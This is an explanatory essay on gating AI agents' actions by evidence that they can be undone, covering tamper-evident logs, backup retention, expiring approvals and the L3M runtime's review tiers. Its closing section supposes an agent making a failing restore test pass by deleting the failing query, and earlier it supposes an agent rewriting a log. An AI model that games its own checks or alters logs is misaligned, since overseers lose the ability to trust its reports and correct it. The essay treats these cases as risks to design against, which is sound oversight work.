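An investigator needs to know whether anyone has altered or removed earlier entries in a log. A hash chain can help. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone changes the third of 1,000 entries, the third hash and every later one no longer match. But a person or agent that controls the log can recalculate those hashes and make the chain valid again. Cutting off the last 50 entries also leaves a valid chain. To detect either change, somebody outside the system must have saved a hash from before the change. If the small company emails the newest hash to its accountant every evening, an agent that rewrites last week's log cannot change the hashes the accountant already has.

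To check a simple chain against a saved hash, the accountant would have to process every entry added since. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses a shorter method. Its software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and Juels and Kaliski mention it as a possible but less efficient way to check the blocks of a file.

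Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The new root is the hash of the old root combined with a hash that covers entries five to eight. The log's operator sends the auditor the hash for entries five to eight, which is called a consistency proof. The auditor combines it with the saved root and checks that the result is the new root. If it is, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a log with a million entries needs only about twenty, or 640 bytes.

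A change made before the auditor saves a root goes undetected, so if roots are saved daily, an agent could have up to a day to remove an entry. The operator could also show different logs to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Auditors also can't use proofs to detect events that never reached the log, such as the entries that Microsoft's collecting programs overwrote before uploading.

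A consistency proof doesn't show that the entries still exist, because the operator can calculate it from saved hashes after deleting the text of every entry. An auditor who wants to be able to read the log later should also request some random entries and check them against the root. The sampling formula applies here too, so these checks would probably reveal the loss of a whole month of entries but not the loss of the one entry that recorded a deletion.

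### Why retention settings need a separate check

A storage service can prove that it holds every byte of a file even if the file is useless. If the small company's backup job wrote a dump of only a few bytes, as GitLab's failing job seemed to do, the file would pass every check described here. So would an outdated backup from last March, or one whose decryption key is lost. Only a restore test is likely to reveal that the contents are unusable, though the file's size and date can give an early warning.

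These checks also don't show how long a copy will last. Suppose that at noon on Monday the service proves it has the company's oldest backup, which is due to expire at 2:00 the next morning. The service calculates its reply from the blocks, the tags and the owner's random values, none of which contains the expiry date, so the reply would be the same if the backup weren't due to expire for another year.

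To find the expiry date, the company has to read the settings that control deletion, including the retention period, any limit on the number of copies, any hold or lock on the backup, and any scheduled destruction of its encryption key. The backup is usable only until the earliest of these deadlines.

The retention settings can't replace the other checks, because a storage area with a 60-day retention rule may be empty. The settings can also change after the company reads them. If an agent shortened the period from 60 days to seven, the service could still pass a possession check until the next cleanup deleted the older copies. The company therefore needs to read the settings again whenever it relies on them, unless a lock prevents anyone from shortening the period.

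## Making an agent's permissions depend on current proof of recovery

Retention settings can change at any time, so information about backups can quickly become outdated. The software that decides whether an agent needs approval could get current information before each action. It would treat an action as reversible only if recent evidence showed that someone could still reverse it after a realistic delay. The check described below is a proposal that combines parts already found in separate systems, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

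### Five questions to answer before a change

The check applies only to actions that already have a label such as Waghmare and Sufi's R1, meaning that the agent can restore the exact earlier state. It can send such an action to a person for approval, but it can't exempt an email or a payment. Before each change, the software needs a "yes" to five questions:

1. Has something saved the earlier state, and can the software read the copy back?
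2. Will the copy outlast the time people may take to notice a mistake, plus the time a restore takes?
3. Has this way of restoring data worked in a recent test?
4. Is the agent unable to delete the copy or shorten its retention period?
5. Will a restore keep the work that other people have done since?

If any answer is "no" or "unknown", the action needs approval.

Several designs already save the earlier state before an agent changes it. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents that takes a snapshot of the affected file, setting or database before any destructive action. It concludes that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". That is true only while the snapshot exists and someone can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi's capture rule, described earlier, has the same limit.

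More must be captured when an agent changes its own instructions or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete capture may include, such as the previous configuration, the versions of tools and outside services, and the steps for restoring them. If the new version of the agent stores its memories in a different format, the old version may be unable to read them.

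The company also has to decide how long a detection delay to allow for, and the average is not enough. If detection delays are exponentially distributed, people notice only 63 percent of mistakes within the average delay. Covering 95 percent takes about three times the average, so a company that notices mistakes after five days on average would need to keep copies for about 15 days.

The question about later work is the hardest to answer fully. A restore can skip rows that someone has since changed, but other work may depend on the mistake without changing the affected rows. Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar problem on a server cluster, where one agent was replacing a faulty software version on three services. Before it repaired one of them, a second agent copied that service's faulty version into a new trial release. Both agents reported success, but the trial release was still faulty.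 A "yes" therefore means only that a restore won't overwrite later changes. Someone may still have to find and repair work that relied on the mistake.

### The check on one database change

Suppose the small company's agent has found 60 payments that look like duplicates and proposes to mark them as refunded. Daily data checks have cut the average time to notice a mistake to five days, so the company allows 15 days for noticing one and an hour for the restore.

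```
needed = 15 days to notice a mistake + 1 hour to restore

copy = old values of the affected rows, saved in a separate account

if  the copy reads back correctly
and the copy expires later than now + needed
and this way of restoring passed a test in the past 7 days
and the agent can neither delete the copy nor change its retention
and the restore skips rows that someone has changed since:
    run the change
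else:                          # any "no" or "unknown"
    ask a person, and show which condition failed
```

The approval software runs these steps under its own account, so the agent neither saves the copy nor answers the questions. At 5:15 on Tuesday afternoon, all the evidence is sound and the change runs. That evening, an administrator who wants to reduce storage costs cuts the retention period from 30 days to three. At 9:00 on Wednesday morning, the agent requests a similar change.

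| Condition | Tuesday, 5:15 p.m. | Wednesday, 9:00 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state captured | Yes, the old values read back correctly | Yes |
| Copy lasts long enough | Yes, 30 days | **No, 3 days** |
| Restore tested recently | Yes, a planted payment came back on Monday | Yes |
| Copy safe from the agent | Yes, its login has no rights in the second account | Yes |
| Later work kept | Yes, the restore skips changed rows | Yes |
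| Result | Run | Ask a person |

The command and the table are the same on both days, so a permanent label on the tool would have let both changes run. With three days of retention, the company could expect to reverse only about 45 percent of such mistakes, compared with more than 99 percent before. The approval request should say why approval is needed, because the person may be able to fix the problem by lengthening the retention period or keeping this one copy longer.

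If the software could not read the retention setting because the storage service was down, the answer would be "unknown" and the result would be the same.

The check does not protect Tuesday's change, which has already run. The approval software should therefore keep a list of past changes and the copies they depend on, and warn someone if a new setting would delete any of those copies early. If the agent had made 20 changes a day for a month, the cut could affect the copies for about 540 of them.

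### Evidence that expires

A stored answer is reliable only for the system state that the software examined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors come from and what controls them, makes the general point that a check goes stale unless it is tied to the version of the resource it examined.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies this idea to business approvals. In one example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The software recorded the amount as one of the facts behind the approval, so the new estimate cancels the permission to pay and the claim goes to a senior reviewer.

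A cancelled permission stays cancelled even if the old value returns. This rule suits backups because changing a shortened retention period back does not recover the copies deleted in the meantime.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 cases they had written by hand. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after it was given. The software detected all 15 and held 14 of the actions. The other action had started while its approval was still valid, so the software had to compensate for it afterwards. The comparison system missed all 15, but the researchers had designed it never to recheck an approval. The replay therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not that it does better than a system that checks approvals again just before acting.

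In this design, an engineer declares in advance whether each action is reversible, and the software does not verify the declaration. Shortening the backup retention period would not affect an agent's permissions unless someone added that period to the recorded facts.

In five cases with many irrelevant events, cancelling permissions after any change led to 74 repeat decisions, while tracking only the relevant facts led to none. But if an engineer leaves out a relevant fact, a permission can remain in force when it should be cancelled. Backups can fail because of retention rules, keys, permissions and account settings, and an engineer can easily miss one. Settings in a backup account seldom change, so the small company could cancel permissions after any change there without causing many repeat decisions.

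Some evidence, such as a restore test, weakens with age even when no event signals the change, so it also needs a time limit. The limits in this table are only examples.

| Evidence | Valid for | Ends early if |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old rows | One change | Someone edits the rows before the change runs |
| Expiry date of the copy | 10 minutes | Anyone changes a setting in the backup account |
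| The agent's permissions | 10 minutes | Anyone edits them |
| Restore test | 7 days | Someone upgrades the database or changes its schema or keys |

The software should also recheck the short-lived evidence immediately before the action. Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant event can occur between the final check and the action. For the payments, the database can save the old values and update the rows in one transaction, so that nobody can edit those rows in between.

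A person's approval can go stale too. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a design for controlling agents that use tools, ties each approval to the exact action, its details, the state of the data and what the person saw on the screen, and lets the agent use it only once. If the bookkeeper approves refunds for 60 payments, the agent cannot use that approval to refund a sixty-first or to run the same update again. The software also records each action before it starts and marks the outcome as unknown if no reply arrives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that blindly retrying then can duplicate an action that succeeded, so the software should check the payments first.

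*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to checkpoints. In its example, an agent has an approved version of a document and a newer version that failed a required check. The agent should not resume from the newer version, and it should resume from the approved one only if the approval still applies when the agent fails. The system therefore has to be able to refuse both.

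### Holds that last until review ends

A hold makes the company less dependent on its estimate of the detection delay, which can be wrong. When the agent changes the 60 payments, the approval software could place a hold on the saved copy and lift the hold only after someone has reviewed the change. If the reviewer is away for a month, the copy remains. Review won't catch every mistake, so the ordinary retention period should start when the hold ends.

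Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention rules by type of action and preserving selected records once someone disputes an action. A company might keep the copy for an agent's edit to a draft for a week, and the copy for a change to payments for two months. If a customer complains, the company would keep the relevant copy and log entries until it has settled the complaint.

People can forget to lift holds, and the copies then pile up, as can happen with PostgreSQL's replication slots. A slot records on the main server how much of the log a standby server has received. PostgreSQL keeps every log segment that the standby still needs, even while the standby is disconnected. In 2017, GitLab's main server removed segments that its standby still needed, and a slot would have kept them.

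The blog post *all your gucs in a row idle replication slot timeout* calls a slot "an open-ended promise", because PostgreSQL keeps the log whether the slot serves a healthy standby or an abandoned trial program. By default, a slot can retain an unlimited amount of log, according to PostgreSQL's *Replication*. Suppose the small company's server writes 2 gigabytes of log a day and has 100 gigabytes free. An abandoned slot would fill the disk in 50 days. If an agent started rewriting large tables and raised the rate to 50 gigabytes a day, the disk would fill in two days and the database would stop.

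An administrator can set a maximum size for the retained log. Once a slot exceeds it, PostgreSQL may remove segments that the standby needs, so the database keeps running but the hold fails. Version 18 added a time limit for inactive slots, which is off by default. It invalidates abandoned slots, but it can also invalidate the slot of a standby that is only down for a long repair. PostgreSQL lists each slot's status, where `wal_removed` means that the required log is gone. Software that relies on a hold can read this status to check whether the hold is still in force.

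To avoid either losing an agent's saved copies or stopping the database, the company could give each hold a named owner and a review date, and limit the total space for held copies. If the copies reached 80 percent of that limit, the approval software would stop letting the agent make unsupervised changes and alert the owners. Customers could still pay their bills while someone caught up on the reviews.

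### How L3M derives its review tiers

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that decides, partly from what it can undo, which of an agent's actions need review. L3M is a runtime, the software that carries out a model's requests and keeps the agent running. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and stores each agent's state in Git.

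Each tool lists the kinds of effect it can have, such as writing files or using the network, and L3M works out the tool's tier from them:

| Tier | What the tool can do |
|---|---|
| Jail | Only read |
| Tame | Make changes that L3M can undo |
| Feral | Make changes that L3M can undo for the agent, though others may have seen them |
| Wild | Make changes that L3M cannot undo |

A tool with several kinds of effect gets the tier of the effect that is hardest to undo. If a tool is declared easier to undo than its effects allow, L3M will not start. By default, every call to a wild tool goes to review, while jail and tame tools run without review.

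A tool also counts as tame if a person has limited in advance where all its effects can reach, even if nobody can undo them. For example, an agent allowed to push code to a particular server may do so without review, although L3M cannot recall the code afterwards. A developer therefore cannot assume that a tame tool's effects can be undone.

### The undo theorem and its assumption

Before a file tool writes, L3M saves the file's old bytes in Git's object store, where Git keeps the contents of files under their hashes. A theorem that Lean has checked states that L3M can restore a recorded edit to the bytes it replaced. The underlying rule is simple. If a change *o* turns state *s* into state *s*′, then

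reverse(*o*) applied to *s*′ gives *s*.

Each change to a file records the file's expected content before the change and its content afterward. Reversing the change swaps the two. In this model, the undo runs only if the file still has the content the agent left, which protects later work.

The proof depends on a named assumption, that Git's object store returns the bytes it hashed. In L3M, a named assumption is a statement about the outside world that appears in the theorem, along with the observations that would prove it false. Here, one such observation would presumably be Git returning different bytes for a saved file. Undoing a commit depends on another assumption, that Git's reset command restores a branch to its earlier position.

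This is more useful than just claiming that edits are reversible, because an operator can see what to test. But Eisenach and colleagues write that the evidence behind a tier "decides nothing at run time". L3M reads only the declared strength of the undo. If an administrator configured Git to delete unreferenced objects immediately, file edits would stay in the tame tier, just as the payments tool kept its label when the retention period fell to three days.

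### What keeps L3M's saved files from being collected

Eisenach and colleagues say that saved bytes last only for the retention window before Git's garbage collection, but they don't say how long that window is. Git's rules help show what its length depends on.

While the agent is working on a turn, there might be nothing in Git that refers to the bytes it has just saved. Git's default grace period would then protect them for two weeks, which is long enough for most turns. At the end of the turn, L3M gathers the saves into one commit on what it calls the agent's undo stream. If a branch or similar reference points to the newest commit in the stream, and each commit refers to the one before, the garbage collector can reach every save and will keep them all, regardless of age.

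L3M also keeps an undo journal, which records the newest commit in the stream for each turn. The journal has its own reference in Git, and only L3M writes to it, so the agent's ordinary tools can't remove it. But it protects the saves only if it records them using the links built into Git's commits and folders, because Git doesn't follow identifiers written as text inside a file. A journal that only listed identifiers wouldn't stop Git from deleting the saves.

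The warning about the retention window suggests at least some saves have no lasting reference. Git counts the two weeks from an object's modification date, so a save from last month could disappear at the first cleanup after it loses its reference.

An operator who wanted 60 days of undo could keep a reference to each stream for that long and have a program read back an old save every day. A missing or altered file would show that the undo no longer worked, and the approval software could then send file edits for review. The repository would grow because Git could not discard the old versions during those 60 days.

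### L3M's evaluation

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent could do under L3M's limits, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent, Claude Opus 5, had three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
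| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% |
| L3M with only tools that need no review | 27.0% |

Without a shell, the agent solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with one. The number of successful attempts fell more sharply, from 34 to 18. Even with a shell and no review, L3M solved fewer tasks than Claude Code, which the researchers attribute to a lack of tuning.

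A reviewer model judges the call safe or wild and may suggest a safer tool. The agent can then go ahead, switch tools or withdraw the call. The question goes to a person only if the two models still disagree after a limited number of rounds. In the tests, the agent switched to a tool that needed no review in about 6 percent of reviewed calls and withdrew 2 percent, while 2.4 percent ended in disagreement. Review increased the number of model calls per attempt by about 85 percent.

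The experiments show the drawbacks of the limits, but they did not measure how often anyone needed the undo or how much damage it repaired. The argument for the undo depends on the theorem and its assumption about Git.

### Which parts of the check already exist

| Part | Where it exists | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Saving state before a change | Waghmare and Sufi, Lyu and colleagues, L3M | Small experiments, and a proof for L3M's file edits |
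| Permission that ends when facts change | Bhadane and colleagues | 42 scripted cases |
| Frequent restore tests | GitLab, AWS Backup | In regular use |
| Copies the agent cannot delete | Separate accounts, write-once storage | In regular use |
| Restores that keep later changes | Waghmare and Sufi | A few file and database tests |
| Holds | Replication slots, legal holds | In regular use for other purposes |
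| One decision based on all of these | Proposal only | None |

Parts that each work on their own can still fail when combined. For example, a restore test may use a different copy from the one needed to undo the agent's change, or the approval software may read the retention setting of the wrong storage area.

### Cost and approval fatigue

The storage is cheap, because the old values of 60 payments take up only a few kilobytes. Paying engineers would probably cost more, since they have to connect the approval software to the database, the storage service, the permission system and the restore tests, and repair those connections when they break.

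Broken connections also produce unnecessary approval requests. If each of the five answers is unknown 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, of changes need approval. An agent that makes 200 changes a day would send about 19 requests. In the replay by Bhadane and colleagues, the number of actions that went to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43.

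A failed restore test is worse because it affects every change at once. The company would receive 200 requests a day, all for the same reason. These would give little protection, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command after a long run of prompts. It would be better to pause that kind of change and alert someone once to repair the backup.

L3M's exchange between models could further reduce the number of requests. About a quarter of all tool calls were reviewed, and 2.4 percent of those ended in disagreement, or roughly six in every thousand tool calls overall. But a reviewer model can be wrong about a backup it has no information on, so it should not be able to override a "no" from the check.

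### Shallow tests

A check that passes may make people less careful. In the earlier example, where undo failed 2 percent of the time, the average loss per mistake was about 21 hours of work. If the check prevented nine in ten of the mistakes that nobody could undo, the average would fall to about three hours. But if the developer then let the agent make seven times as many mistakes without supervision, the total loss would be about the same as before.

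The result also depends on what the restore test examines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running such agents, says that a pass covers only the conditions in the trials. It recommends confirming that the intended fault occurred and repeating the test. It also recommends including a deliberately naive method that should fail, since the test is too weak if that method passes.

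The small company could test its approval check in the same way. Once a month, it could set the retention period of a test storage area to three days and confirm that the software asks for approval, then check that a change with sound evidence goes through. Zhang and Liu require both kinds of case because a system that always refused would pass a test that included only changes it should block. Their experiments also show that an agent can restore a rejected version exactly, repair it and finish the task, so a good final result doesn't prove that the recovery followed the rules.

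### Agents that maintain their own backups

Companies increasingly use agents to run their servers, including the backups. An agent that can edit the backup job, the restore test and the retention rule controls the evidence that its own permissions depend on. Even if the agent intends no harm, it might fix a failing test by removing the query that failed, and the test would then pass with the fault still there.

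In L3M, whoever can produce an effect must not also authorise it, and the same rule would help here. The rule also covers agents that improve L3M itself, so someone other than the agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. At the small company, the agent could propose a new backup schedule, but a person would approve it. A separate account would store the test queries, time limits and results. Changes to backups are rare enough that approving each one should not tire anyone.

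This is harder for a company with one administrator who uses the same agent for everything. A second agent could review the changes, but if it uses the same model, it may make the same mistakes. The administrator can at least keep retention rules and deletion rights out of both agents' reach.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a recovery action has authority of its own and can cause the failure it is meant to prevent, as GitLab's engineers found when they wiped the wrong database while rebuilding a standby. Once an agent starts repairing the backup system, the last restore test no longer applies. The approval software should then discard that test's result and block the agent's other unsupervised changes until a new test passes.
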